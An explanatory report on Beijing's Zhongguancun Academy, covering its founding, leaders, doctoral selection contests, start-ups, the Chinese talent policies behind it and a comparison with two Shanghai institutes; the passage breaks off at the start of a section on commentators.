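# The Zhongguancun Academy in China's national strategy for AI talent

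## What the academy is and how it trains researchers

The Beijing Zhongguancun Academy (北京中关村学院) is a state institution in Beijing's Haidian district that trains doctoral students in artificial intelligence jointly with 31 Chinese universities. It opened in September 2024 and is named after Zhongguancun, the part of northwest Beijing where much of China's computer industry developed. It operates as one organization with the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which handles applied research and helps researchers found companies. Officials and newspapers in Beijing present the pair as a model of how a city can plan its universities, research and supply of skilled people together.

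Most of the public detail about the academy comes from its own staff, through state and Party media. Much of it dates from a few days in June 2026, when reporters from several outlets visited the campus on an organised press tour and interviewed the same handful of people. Agreement between those outlets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. There is also little independent evidence to settle their disagreements, such as those about money.

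### Two bodies on one campus

The Ministry of Education and the Beijing municipal government jointly founded the academy on 13 September 2024, according to labindex's *ZGCA*, an entry in an anonymous online index of AI laboratories. The entry dates the Zhongguancun institute to 28 October 2024 and places it under the city's science and technology commission. An anonymous index is weak evidence for such exact dates, but they are consistent with Beijing Youth Daily's *北京中关村两院探索发展新范式* (2026), which described both bodies as less than two years old in June 2026.

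In June 2024 the academy's site, one zone of the Haidian Dayue Information Technology Park, consisted of empty buildings, according to Deep News' *Education Adapts to Technology, Talent Follows Industry Trends*, a machine-translated article from February 2026. Within three months the founders had fitted out the buildings and picked more than 300 doctoral students from the 31 universities.

The arrangement is officially described as "one body, two institutes". The academy trains people and experiments with teaching, while the Zhongguancun institute develops technology and brings it to market. Dong Bin, the academy's executive vice-president, describes the relationship as multiplication rather than addition because he says each side amplifies the other, as Du, Li and Jia reported in *（活力中国调研行）关村两院“乘法效应”培育AI新人才* (2026). Beijing Youth Daily compares the arrangement to a shop with a workshop at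 the back.

The two are barely separate in daily work. They share a campus, count their research projects together, and have some staff who hold posts in both. Founding them separately probably has a practical use, because a body under the education ministry can take in doctoral students, and a body under the science commission is better placed to run applied research and spin off companies.

The academy recently gained a second name, the National AI Academy. In July 2026 the city issued a plan for using AI in scientific research from 2026 to 2028, which includes building a "National AI Academy" to a high standard (Wu, *北京发布人工智能赋能科学研究实施方案*, 2026). By September the name was in use at the academy. *大学“开学第一课”* (Wang, 2026), a China Youth Daily report on a lecture for new students, gives the venue as the National AI Academy (Beijing), followed by the old name.

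### The people in charge

Liu Tie-Yan is both president of the academy and secretary of its Communist Party committee, according to Wang's report. Liu came from Microsoft Research, where, according to labindex, Liu had been a distinguished scientist in the group that applied AI to the natural sciences and assistant managing director of the Asian laboratory in Beijing. Labindex also lists Liu as chairman of the Zhongguancun institute.

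Among the leaders below Liu, Labindex lists Qin Tao as a vice-president, but by November 2026 Qin was executive president, the title given in Science and Technology Daily's *关口前移，发掘培育有创新潜质的AI人才* (2026), an article about the school for teenagers that the academy helped to set up. Dong Bin was executive vice-president when reporters visited in June. Executive president (执行院长) and executive vice-president (常务副院长) are separate posts, so Qin's promotion does not necessarily mean that Dong was replaced. Qin also came from Microsoft Research, as a research manager in the same AI-for-science effort. Dong, a mathematician, also holds a chair at Peking University.

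Shao Bin has led the Zhongguancun institute since 2024. Shao's web page, *Bin Shao*, lists the title of president and a full professorship at the academy. Before that, Shao was a senior principal research manager at Microsoft Research AI for Science and started its computational biology and scientific computing groups. Labindex lists two more Microsoft Research alumni: Zheng Shuxin, deputy director of the institute, and Liu Haiguang, chief scientist. Other vice-presidents came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

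A large part of one Microsoft research group, or at least of its leadership, has moved to a state institution in Beijing. This helps explain why drug design, genome models and molecular simulation feature prominently in the academy's research, since they are close to what the same people worked on at Microsoft. The move also makes it harder to describe the academy's model as purely domestic, because several of the people now in charge of training China's researchers made their careers in an American company's laboratory.

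Shao's case for a new kind of institution is that AI technology is flourishing in China but revolutionary applications remain scarce. Shao made this case at a forum in Beijing in March 2025 and called for a system that would link industry, universities, research and investment, as Zhang reported in *Nation's expertise in AI tech spotlighted* (2025). The training programme follows from that diagnosis, since a shortage of applications is a reason to pick students who want to build things and to put companies within walking distance.

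### From the entrance contest to a company

Jia Zuolong, a doctoral student whom several reporters met in June 2026, shows how the system is meant to work. The academy trains Jia jointly with the Beijing Institute of Technology, according to the Beijing News's *活力中国调研行｜博士创业不到一年，AI产品用户覆盖28个省份* (2026). China News Service's *（活力中国调研行）跨界人才聚力未来产业 北京创新创业活力持续释放* (2026) names a third partner, Westlake University in Hangzhou.

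Every student at the academy is a doctoral student at one of its 31 partner universities, according to CCTV News's *活力中国调研行丨一条连廊连起产学研 北京打造全链条创新生态* (2026). The partner university therefore very likely awards the doctorate, and neither CCTV News nor the Beijing News mentions a degree of the academy's own. This would limit how radical the academy can be, since it can change students' daily work but a university elsewhere presumably still decides whether a thesis earns a degree.

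Candidates with a place at a partner university must also go through two twelve-hour contests to get into the academy. In the first, from eight in the morning to eight in the evening, they work on open-ended AI problems. In the second, a hackathon, the organisers put them into random teams, and each team must come up with an idea for a company, write the business plan and pitch it the same day. Dong told the Beijing News that the academy looks for experience of founding companies, ability across disciplines, contributions to open-source software and skill at defining a problem.

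Contests like these probably find people whom written examinations miss, but they also favour people who are quick and persuasive. In an interview about teenagers, Qin told Science and Technology Daily that people who work in AI now need to find problems, judge answers and stick with research over the long term. A twelve-hour contest can reveal something about the first two abilities but very little about the third, which matters most in a doctorate.

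Students join a research project on their first day, instead of taking courses first as is usual, and work out from the project what they need to learn. Chen Kai, who leads the academy's research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical machines), told CCTV News that students then look for the knowledge they lack. They also choose their own courses, which Dong compares to ordering dishes from a menu instead of taking the set meal. By June 2026, the academy offered more than 30 courses.

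Du and colleagues found that the academy also stresses basic theory and classic courses, so CCTV News's report that course content has to come from the previous three to six months cannot be true of the whole curriculum. It is more plausible for the classes taught by people from industry. Gao Jing, a doctoral student, said these teachers are co-founders or chief scientists of companies and bring problems from their own work, which Gao thought was hard to find at an ordinary university.

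Students can propose projects, and 11 of the academy's roughly 120 projects began that way. The academy helps students draft these proposals, funds the projects, assigns mentors from industry and holds regular progress meetings, according to Capital Education's *北京：教学围着项目转 推进教育科技人才一体发展* (2026). A student may therefore answer to both academics and people from companies.

The academy's favourite example is a system for breast surgery, which reporters saw more than once. Zhang Boya, one of the initiators, had the idea during clinical training. The team's six members came from different universities and disciplines and met at the academy. They want to pair an ultrasound system that builds a three-dimensional image of the tissue in real time with a surgical robot that adjusts to the tissue as it cuts. Liu Caiyi (2026), in *Students develop AI system for minimally invasive breast tumors surgery*,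 reported the team's goals rather than measured results: reconstruction within seconds and up to 95% accuracy in marking out the different parts of the image. A medical student, a computer scientist and a roboticist from separate universities seem unlikely to start such a project together in an ordinary doctoral programme.

Jia took the commercial route, joining the academy's incubation scheme the month after enrolling. "I came here to start a business," Jia told China News Service. Jia and three fellow students set out to build an AI assistant for law firms. The user describes a case in ordinary language, and the software plans the work, looks up statutes and similar cases, checks the evidence for gaps and contradictions, prompts the user for missing facts and drafts the documents. It runs on a large model that the academy developed and draws on a database of more than 190 million court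 judgments.

The team registered its company within a week in February 2026 and released the product in April. By June it had its first revenue and, by Jia's account, users in 28 provinces. Jia also said that 82% of the legal documents are used directly and that the product had helped to win two cases. The 82% is harder to credit than the team's speed without knowing who decides that a document is good enough or how many documents the figure covers.

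Some of that speed comes from the surroundings. The company is based a few minutes' walk from the academy in the Zhongguancun AI Beiwei Community, an incubator that offers small teams cheaper computing, access to models and some funding. The academy and the institute also run a business school for AI founders and have set up 19 joint research bodies with companies. The academy's education foundation owns a company called the "garage platform". Through it, the parties settle income from intellectual property and any donated shares when a start-up forms, which is sensible because disputes over ownership get worse once a company is worth something.

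This closeness can also create a conflict of interest. Chen is both a supervisor and the founder of a robotics company, and nearly half of the company's technical staff are Chen's own students. A supervisor who needs a product shipped has a reason to keep a student on work that adds little to a thesis, and a student who depends on that supervisor is in a weak position to object. CCTV News presented the arrangement as combining teaching with product development, and it may work that way for many students. Beijing Youth Daily's account of the ownership rules covers intellectual property and donated shares, but not what students receive for working for a supervisor's company.

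### Growth and first results

The academy grew from a first intake of more than 300 students to about 600 by June 2026, with some 200 teachers and researchers. The number of projects rose from more than 80 in February 2026 to about 120 in June. Du and colleagues reported plans for about 330 more students that year, and Wang counted nearly 300 newcomers at the opening lecture on 7 September. If few earlier students have left, which is likely in a two-year-old doctoral programme, the academy now has about 900. None of these reports gives a budget for either body, so we can't calculate the cost per student from them.

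The scientific result that the academy's promoters cite most is Z212, a candidate drug meant to turn the immune system against tumours. Yu Feng's group at the Zhongguancun institute used AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little human direction, to analyse data, propose the drug's biological target and help validate it. The Z stands for Zhongguancun and the number for 12 February 2025, the day the group identified the target. Deep News reported that the work took six months where a conventional team would need a year, and that Z212 suppressed tumours by 83.7% in mice. Labindex reports the same percentage for "tumor growth inhibition", which normally measures how much less tumours grew in treated animals than in untreated ones.

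This is a promising but early result. Neither account gives the type of tumour, the dose or the number of mice, and Deep News adds only that Z212 did better than unnamed "mainstream products". Many cancer drugs that work well in mice later fail in patients. According to labindex, Z212 is now a preclinical candidate, meaning that it has been chosen for the safety studies required before any human trial. The project is stronger evidence for the academy's method than for the drug, because a new institution went from target to candidate within about a year of opening, in a field its leaders already knew from Microsoft.

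Reported figures for start-up funding vary widely. Deep News put the total at nearly 200 million yuan in January 2026. On 14 June the Beijing News reported more than 800 million yuan, with a combined valuation above 6 billion yuan before the newest investment. The next day Beijing Youth Daily reported more than 300 million yuan, a little over 40 million US dollars. Beijing Youth Daily also reported more than a hundred projects in incubation, while the Beijing News reported 20-odd, so the two papers were evidently counting different things.

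Beijing Youth Daily's total of over 300 million yuan looks too low, given other figures in the same article. The article reports that Chen's company, Shendu Jizhi (深度机智), had raised 300 million yuan over three rounds, and that Xinzhu Shidai (新烛时代), a company applying AI to energy, had raised 100 million. Xinzhu Shidai's founder, Wang Yue, leads the academy's energy research. Together, the two companies had raised 400 million yuan. The total may have been out of date or left out one of the later rounds.

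Students' own companies have a modest share of either total. The two research leaders' companies account for all of the funding if the total is 300 million, and about half if it is 800 million. In the second case, the remaining 400 million covers every other venture, including any founded by other staff. The Beijing News counted 11 student projects among those in incubation but gave no sum for them, and the June coverage of Jia's company mentions revenue but no investment. So far investors have mostly backed scientists who were already established when they joined the academy. That is normal for companies this young, but it means the funding total is evidence of whom the academy has recruited and not yet of what its training produces.

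## The national policies behind the academy

The academy serves a national aim that Chinese officials call training at home (自主培养), meaning that China should educate its top researchers itself instead of relying on study abroad and recruitment from other countries. *From a Catching Mode to a Leading Mode* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025), a study of China's 2024 higher-education reforms, uses the more literal translation "autonomous talent cultivation".

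The motive is partly defensive. Li and colleagues connect the reforms to the US government's 2017 announcement that it would limit student visas in science and engineering, and to the Biden administration's later focus on separating the two countries' technology sectors. If China can't count on places in American laboratories, it has a strong reason to build up its own doctoral programmes. In November 2025 the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, told the state news agency Xinhua that China would speed up the training of homegrown talent, particularly in AI and integrated circuits, according to MLex's *China steps up drive to train top talent in AI, chipmaking* (2025).

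Recruitment from abroad continues alongside training at home. Beijing's municipal five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), provides for hiring leading scientists worldwide and taking on more international postdoctoral researchers. *北京：铸就全球创新策源高地* (Bao, 2026), an article in the state magazine Liaowang, describes a city scheme that lets foreign scientists in Beijing research topics of their choice.

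### From the Party Congress to the five-year plans

The report of the 2022 Party Congress was the first to give education, science and talent a joint chapter, according to Deep News. The chapter began what officials now call the integrated reform of education, science and talent, in which the state plans universities, research and the supply of skilled people together. The academy, established two years later, serves an aim set in that chapter.

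In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted the integrated reform as a task for the whole country. The academy's preparatory group had existed since 7 June, according to China Education Daily's *在这里，人才培养被重新定义* (2026). So the Plenum can't have started the academy, although it gave the project a much stronger political justification.

The policy closest to the academy's daily work came that October, when the Party and government leadership issued an opinion on doctoral education. Li and colleagues explain that it proposes joint enrolment, supervisors with posts at two institutions, shared resources, jointly developed courses and dual degrees. The academy had opened a month earlier with students from 31 universities, so it looks like an early trial of what the leadership was about to recommend more widely. China Education Daily calls the academy an experimental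 plot that the central and local governments tend together.

The academy is also small enough to be called an experiment. It takes about 330 doctoral students a year, or roughly one for every 420 that Chinese universities admitted in 2022 (139,000 in total). It can significantly affect the national supply of researchers only if other institutions copy it.

The national plan for building a strong education system by 2035, issued in January 2025, calls for better ways to find and train exceptionally innovative people. It includes the "Tuoying" scheme (脱颖计划) for senior secondary pupils with potential in fields such as AI and space exploration. The academy's leaders cite this provision as the basis for their school for teenagers.

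Other policies change which subjects universities teach. Under rules from March 2024, the education ministry updates its catalogue of undergraduate programmes every year, and universities should close programmes that have enrolled nobody for five straight years. A system of red and yellow cards warns of programmes whose graduates struggle to find work and steers support towards fields such as AI. A national plan continues the adjustment of university subjects from 2025 to 2027. In Beijing, universities had added 220 programmes in AI, quantum technology and other urgently needed fields by September 2025, according to Deep News.

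These rules affect the academy mostly through its partner universities, because the academy itself has projects but no subject departments. Deep News reports that changing a university programme means reorganising departments, staff and resources while the technology changes every month. The academy's structure lets it avoid this problem. Its students come from more than 50 fields, though, and they can have trouble understanding each other. Wu Qianyun, a physical chemist from Xiamen University, at first struggled to follow teammates from computer science on a solid-state battery project. But when the team's model produced promising predictions, Wu thought they needed checking against the physics of how ions move. The team went back over the data and found that fluctuations in it had distorted some of the results.

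In October 2025 the Fourth Plenum again called for education, science and talent to advance together. The national 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for faster training of strategic scientists, leading technologists, outstanding engineers and skilled workers. The academy opened more than a year before the plenum, so the plan is better read as later support for an experiment that was already running. Deep News, however, presents the academy as one of the bodies that Beijing set up to implement the plan.

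These national provisions set aims but do not name the academy. In the chapter of Beijing's own plan on the integrated reform, the city commits to "build the Zhongguancun Academy well" (建好中关村学院), in a list that also includes new national colleges for life sciences and integrated circuits. The same chapter links training at home to technological independence. The commitment is only a few characters long and has no budget or target for student numbers, so it does more to secure the academy's political standing than its resources.

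### How Beijing carries the policy out

In spring 2025 the city's Party committee set up a leading group for education, science and talent. Beijing Youth Daily dates it to March and calls it the first in the country, while Deep News gives 15 April. Both could be right if the committee decided to form the group in March and launched it in April. The group's office is in the city's science and technology commission, which also oversees the Zhongguancun institute, according to the labindex entry.

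By June 2026 the group had dealt with 36 major matters. One was a decision to place 48 urgently needed or forward-looking subjects at Beijing's universities. Others concerned individual offers to leading scientists, and housing, health care and school places for the people the city wants to attract. A university can't arrange most of these things alone, which is a good reason to have such a group. But the number of matters it has dealt with doesn't show whether any of the measures worked.

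The group also worked on rules for turning university research into products. Under a draft described by Deep News, universities could give researchers ownership or long-term use of their results and let them start a company before settling the rights. Deep News also reports that joint projects by students and supervisors may count towards a degree under new regulations. This could matter a great deal to the academy's students, because a student who has spent three years building a product must also write a thesis to graduate if the partner university accepts nothing else.

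The search for talent starts well before the doctorate. In March 2025 the academy and Haidian's education authority opened the Beijing Youth School of Artificial Intelligence (北京少年人工智能学院) for pupils aged roughly 13 to 17, who stay at their ordinary schools and attend at weekends and in the holidays. It took its first 32 pupils in October 2025 and another 26 in September 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily. Applicants attend a camp where they work on problems from researchers' projects. Those admitted take six core courses, totalling 90 class hours, then spend nine months on a project with a researcher and a schoolteacher as mentors.

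Beijing Youth Daily had already reported 60 pupils in June 2026, more than the two intakes combined. There was probably another class between them, since Science and Technology Daily mentions three classes but gives the size of only two. If that class had about 28 pupils, the figures would agree and the total would be 86.

Qin Tao, the academy's executive president, presents the school as part of Beijing's implementation of the 2035 education plan. The school fits the Tuoying scheme only loosely, because the scheme is for senior secondary pupils and the school begins two years earlier. Qin argues for starting early on the grounds that AI lacks the well-established competitions used to identify gifted children in mathematics and physics, and that universities have no good way to share their laboratories with schools.

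Some of the pupils are very able. Li Qiuyi, a researcher at the academy, developed a genome model with a pupil in the first year of senior secondary school and judged the pupil's work as good as that of some doctoral students. Zhou Lin, deputy head of the city's education commission, said that such results prove the value of early contact with research. They are better evidence that the school selects its pupils well, since it picks about 30 at a time from more than 50 partner schools in Beijing, and many of them would probably have done well elsewhere.

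For undergraduates, the city has a separate scheme called Qiyan (启研), which funds research projects that students design themselves. It has supported 1,612 students, and 396 of the 397 who have graduated went on to further study, according to China Youth Daily's *北京：聚力基础研究 培育创新沃土* (2026). Most students who apply for research money as undergraduates already intend to continue studying, so the high rate may not be due to the scheme.

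### What counts as a new-type R&D institution

Reporters often describe the academy and the Zhongguancun institute as new types of organisation, which can be confused with an official category, the new-type R&D institution (新型研发机构). The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) defines such an institution as an independent legal entity that mainly does research, develops technology or provides research services. It can register as a private non-profit body, a public institution or a company.

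Its money should come from its founders, sales of technology and services, government purchases and research grants. If it has several investors, it should normally have a board that chooses the president and reviews budgets and salaries. It chooses its own research topics, recruits openly and pays market salaries tied to performance, and it can reward inventors with shares. Evaluation should put weight on the quality of the innovation and what users think of it.

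New-type institutions have freedom in management, but the state can still be their founder and main funder. They can register as public institutions, which government departments create and lead, according to the translator's note in the English translation published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The ministry also requires Party organisations inside them. CSET therefore goes too far when it introduces them as "not state-run".

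The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing contrasts most clearly with a traditional state institute because it has no administrative rank, no state staffing posts and no fixed funding per head. In a traditional institute, the state approves a quota of permanent jobs and funds the institute accordingly, so a director who wants to hire an unusual candidate may have no post to offer. Deng, Wang and Meng (2026) report in *北京加强基础研究蹚新路* that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another new-type institution, get resources as soon as the management meeting approves a project.

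A university's main task, unlike that of a new-type institution, is to teach and award degrees. New-type institutions may also train students. The National Institute of Biological Sciences, Beijing's first such institution, has produced 560 graduates, according to Beijing Daily's *10家新型研发机构推动成果产出* (2026). National laboratories are larger and are built to carry out strategic missions under central policy. Beijing has four and counts them separately from its new-type institutions, but a city official told Beijing Daily that the new-type institutions had also provided lessons for running national laboratories.

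By this definition, the Zhongguancun institute looks very much like a new-type institution. Its main tasks are research and commercialisation, and it has both a chairman and a president, which suggests it has the board structure the ministry recommends. Its rules also allow part-time founders, which helped persuade Chen Kai, the robotics researcher, to start a company despite worries about money, staff and computing power.

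The academy is a poor fit because its main task is training. The ministry tells the bodies that supervise new-type institutions to keep them focused on research and to stop them from expanding into other fields, and a college with hundreds of doctoral students would be hard to reconcile with that rule. One person is also both the academy's president and its Party secretary, and there is no sign of a board.

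The academy does share the category's approach to evaluation. China Education Daily reports that Li Qiuyi joined because the academy judges research by its real effects instead of the number of papers. At a large technology company, Li had built a DNA model that received little attention because an American model, Evo 2, came out days later. At the academy, Li's team had the computing power and staff to develop a successor, Carbon, in a little over a year. Li said that Carbon matches versions of Evo 2 more than twice its size and uses computing power 275 times as efficiently.

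Press coverage omits the legal registration of both bodies, whether their staff hold state posts, and how their pay is set. New-type institutions differ most from traditional ones on these points, so the judgment that the institute fits the new type well remains provisional.

Beijing counts ten new-type R&D institutions but publicises their number more than their names. Qianlong's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) gives their fields, including quantum technology, AI and brain science, but does not list the institutions. Beijing Daily also gives the total but mentions neither the academy nor the Zhongguancun institute. The best evidence that the academy is one of the ten is a CCTV News report, which calls it a "new-type education and research institution" and soon afterwards refers to ten "such" new-type R&D institutions in the city.

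That wording is probably imprecise. Beijing's five-year plan lists the academy and new-type R&D institutions as separate items in the same sentence. Reporters on the June 2026 press tour also applied the official label to the biology institute, the brain institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but discussed the academy under training. So the academy is very likely not among the ten. The Zhongguancun institute probably isn't either, though this is less certain because it fits the definition more closely. Being on the list may not matter much in practice, because the city also gives lump-sum funding to six research bodies outside the ten.

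## How it compares with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai Innovation Institute

Two institutes in Shanghai resemble the academy in different ways. They are easy to confuse because the short forms of their Chinese names, 期智 (Qizhi) and 创智 (Chuangzhi), differ by one character. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院) is a research institute led by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whose Chinese given name is Qizhi. The Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院) trains doctoral students in AI.

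### The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Yao won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing and founded its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), where Yao is still dean, according to an IIIS biography.

Yao had already led a similar institute, the Nanjing Turing AI Institute, which Tsinghua and the government of Nanjing's Qixia district set up in April 2018, as IIIS reported in *Tsinghua-Nanjing Joint Establishment of Nanjing Turing AI Institute* (2018). Nanjing's Party secretary and a vice mayor attended the ceremony. The partners also signed nine projects that day, including work on new drugs, cell therapy and legal data, all based in one industrial park in Qixia. The district got a famous scientist and technology projects, and Yao got a research body with closer links to companies than a university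 department usually has.

The Shanghai institute followed in January 2020. *知彼知己* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Vigor Media, describes it as an independent non-profit legal entity that Yao initiated with the city government's support. The outlet is a distant source for these details, but the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's report on 2025 also lists Qi Zhi among the city's new-type R&D institutions. Shanghai had registered 36 of them by then. According to the commission's report on 2024, the city gives long-term funding to those that carry out strategic tasks. Qi Zhi is a plausible recipient because it works on quantum computing and cryptography.

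Shanghai has since used the same approach in mathematics. In January 2024 it opened an institute for mathematics and interdisciplinary research under the Fields Medal winner Shing-Tung Yau (not Yao). The city and Fudan University support it, as Dou (2024) reported in *Shanghai Puts Fields Medal Winner in Charge of New Math Center*.

Qi Zhi's research covers AI, quantum information and the use of computing in fields such as biology, finance and materials. Many of its senior researchers keep their posts at universities, including Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang. Xu Wei, for example, was assistant dean of IIIS when the Nanjing institute opened, and by 2025 was also leading research at Qi Zhi. These double appointments give Shanghai access to Tsinghua professors who might never leave Beijing, but the institute has to share their time with their universities.

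Qi Zhi also has doctoral students, although it is mainly a research body. In September 2025 it launched a "Future Scholars" scheme, mostly with four Shanghai universities: Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tongji, East China Normal and ShanghaiTech. According to its home page, the institute applied to the Ministry of Education for its own allocation of doctoral places. The students do research with its senior scientists. One student, Wang Junjie, worked with a part-time researcher on a paper that won an award at a leading multimedia conference in 2025.

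Its industry partners are mostly large companies. It works with Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto on subjects such as data privacy and autonomous driving, and the science commission reports that its camera-based driver-assistance technology is widely used.

### The Shanghai Innovation Institute

The Shanghai Innovation Institute opened in September 2024, the same month as the academy. Zhuang reports in *Shanghai tests new model to train AI scientist-entrepreneurs* that the Ministry of Education and the city founded it together, and that it recruits students jointly with 31 universities. Graduates receive a degree from their home university and a certificate from the institute. China Business Times, in *“研创学”一体，上海解锁AI人才培育新路径* (2026), describes the institute's work as training talent within China, which is also how officials describe the academy's work.

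The academy also has 31 partner universities. Because the same ministry is behind both schemes, the two lists probably overlap a great deal and may even be identical, though the matching number doesn't prove that they are. China Education Daily's *科研作底色 创业焕光彩* (2026) mentions the Shanghai institute's 31 partners without naming them.

Much of the recent evidence also has the same weakness as the evidence on the academy. The press tour that went to Beijing in June visited the Shanghai institute on 9 July 2026, and several reporters quoted the same official, Ding Xiaodong, the institute's Party secretary and executive vice-president.

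The institute held five recruitment camps in its first year, which drew more than 3,300 applicants and admitted about 800, or roughly one in four. Yang's *Young minds, bold dreams* (2025) reports that the total included 261 people admitted for 2026, so not all of the 800 had started by then. In July 2026, Xinhua's *Innovation institute in Shanghai cultivates top-tier talents for artificial intelligence* (2026) still put the number of doctoral students at more than 800. But in Xinhua's *加快探索人工智能顶尖人才培养新路* (2026), Ye Fan, a full-time mentor, said that about 520 were studying there and another 200 to 300 would arrive in September. If they all came, the institute now has about 700 to 800 students, compared with about 900 at the academy.

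Xinmin Evening News (2025) describes four kinds of camp, one for each season:

- The spring camp is for people who have passed the national entrance examination for postgraduates.
- The summer camp takes undergraduates in their third and fourth years. Those whom the institute accepts can then go back to their universities and apply for a doctoral place.
- The autumn camp gives a second choice to students who already have a place at another university.
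- The winter camp is for people already at work, such as founders with venture capital and engineers with important results at large companies. They can take the doctorate without giving up their jobs.

The academy's contests most resemble the autumn camp, because they are for candidates who already have a place at a partner university. The Shanghai institute therefore searches more widely, and its winter camp could bring in experienced people who would never apply for an ordinary full-time doctorate.

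Ding told Xinmin Evening News that the institute wants people with ambition, courage, vision, potential and a "short circuit" in their perception of risk, because people sensitive to risk won't attempt the hardest problems. China Daily's *Shanghai Innovation Institute marks first anniversary with AI innovations* (2025) attributes nearly the same list to Wu Libo, a vice-president, but ends it with "risk awareness", which is almost the opposite and probably a mistranslation.

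Students can change supervisors and topics after admission, and there is no fixed or minimum length of study. They can join existing projects or propose their own, which go through the same review as proposals from staff. Approved projects receive computing power. The institute manages its projects like investments and lets them fail early, according to CCTV News's *不到两年孵化26家企业！这所学院有何特别* (2026).

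The institute doesn't judge students or staff by how many papers they publish. Cai Panpan, a mentor there and an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said nobody at the institute asks how many papers Cai has published in a year (Jin, 2026, *博士不看论文KPI却手握顶级offer，上海革新AI人才培养*). An "impact index" also counts downloads of open-source software, use of models, and numbers of users and customers. This should reward useful work that doesn't fit into a paper. But people can chase downloads just as they chase publications, and the number of users is a poor measure of theoretical research that may take ten years to matter.

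The first six doctoral students graduated on 30 June 2026, less than two years after the institute opened, which would be very fast for a whole doctorate. The camps are also open to first-year doctoral students, so some of the six had probably begun their doctorates before they arrived, and the institute can take only part of the credit for their training.

Four of the six graduates went into research or teaching, according to Xinmin Evening News's *首届博士毕业生去哪儿？* (2026). Ma Weijie, who published a paper in *Nature* on glasses-free 3D displays, stayed at the institute. Two others joined universities and one went to a national-level laboratory. The remaining two entered industry, one at a large AI company and the other at a robotics start-up. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but more of them went into research or teaching than the institute's publicity about entrepreneurs would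 suggest.

Its students do start companies, though. The institute had incubated 10 companies by September 2025 and 26 by July 2026, 17 of them founded by students. Ding's staff put the combined valuation of the 26 at more than 4 billion yuan (about 560 million US dollars). Six weeks earlier, China Education Daily had reported 24 companies worth more than 3 billion yuan. Two new companies are unlikely to be worth a billion yuan, so the total probably depends heavily on what investors paid in a few recent funding rounds.

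Some of the money goes to established researchers, as in Beijing. Sun Tianxiang, who had led development of an early Chinese open-source chatbot, joined the Shanghai institute as an assistant professor in March 2025. Sun's company, which builds AI systems that carry out research automatically, raised tens of millions of dollars in its first year.

### The three bodies compared

| | Zhongguancun Academy | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai Innovation Institute |
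|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Ministry of Education and Beijing, 2024 | Andrew Yao, with support from Shanghai, 2020 | Ministry of Education and Shanghai, 2024 |
| Legal category | Unclear; very likely not a new-type R&D institution | New-type R&D institution (non-profit) | Unclear; Xinhua calls it a new type of training institution |
| Main purpose | Doctoral training in AI | Research in AI, quantum information and related fields | Doctoral training in AI |
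| Students | About 900 (estimate), with 31 universities | Joint doctoral students, mainly with four Shanghai universities | 700 to 800 (estimate), with 31 universities |
| Degree | Very likely from the partner university | Probably from the partner university | From the home university, plus a certificate |
| Leadership | Liu Tie-Yan, president and Party secretary | Andrew Yao, president | Ding Xiaodong, Party secretary and executive vice-president |
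| Route to industry | Start-ups, supported by the Zhongguancun institute and a nearby incubator | Joint research with large companies | Start-ups, supported by the institute's own business centre |

Ding contrasts the Shanghai Innovation Institute with universities' AI schools and big companies' start-up platforms, but does not compare it with the academy. The comparisons here are inferences from the features in the table and don't come from a named analyst.

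Like the academy, Qi Zhi has a city's backing and can organise research without a university's departments. It is even more like the academy's partner, the Zhongguancun institute, because both exist mainly to do research and put it to use. The main difference from the academy is that Qi Zhi depends more on one person. It bears Yao's name and draws on his connections at Tsinghua, so finding a successor would be much harder. If Liu Tie-Yan left the academy, it would still have its students, partner universities and ministry backing.

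Qi Zhi's experience also helps explain why the Ministry of Education is a founder of the academy. A city can give a scientist money, buildings and freedom in hiring, but the ministry controls the supply of doctoral places. Qi Zhi had been open for more than five years when it launched its Future Scholars scheme, and it had to apply to the ministry for places. The academy had doctoral students from the day it opened.

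As a doctoral programme, the academy resembles the Shanghai Innovation Institute more than the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The academy and the Innovation Institute opened in the same month, with the same ministry as co-founder and the same number of partner universities. Both select students through practical contests, let them propose projects and encourage them to start companies. Given these similarities, the ministry was probably testing one design in two cities, so Beijing deserves less credit for inventing the model than its newspapers suggest.

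The scheme is small even across two cities. Together the two bodies take in between 500 and 650 doctoral students a year, roughly one in 250 of the number Chinese universities admitted in 2022. But the ministry could compare the two cities to learn which results depend on local conditions. If students in both did better than similar students who stayed at their home universities, the scheme's design would be a more likely explanation than the quality of one city's staff. To find out, the ministry would have to follow both the scheme's students and those who stayed.

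Chen Kai's company can create a conflict of interest at the academy, and the same kind of conflict could arise in Shanghai, where Luo Jianlan is both a full-time mentor and chief scientist at the robotics company AgiBot. Cai's preference that students wait until their research is mature before founding a company offers some protection, but a student with a more impatient supervisor couldn't rely on it.

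The academy and the Shanghai Innovation Institute differ more in their research than in their training. The academy's best-known projects apply AI to biology and medicine. The Shanghai institute does some of this work too, including an inhaled antibody against influenza, but it puts more emphasis on general-purpose models. In October 2026 it reported in its research news that MOSS-Image, an image model whose development students led, had passed two million downloads within a week. The team trained the model entirely on Chinese computing hardware. Outsiders can download and test such a model, which they can't do with the academy's cancer drug.

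## How Western and Chinese commentators read the academy

Commentators have written a great deal about China's AI talent but very little about the academy. Signed analysis that names the academy seems to be rare, at least in English, and someone who works there co-wrote the main example. The best-known critics discuss the wider system, so applying their arguments to the academy takes some care.

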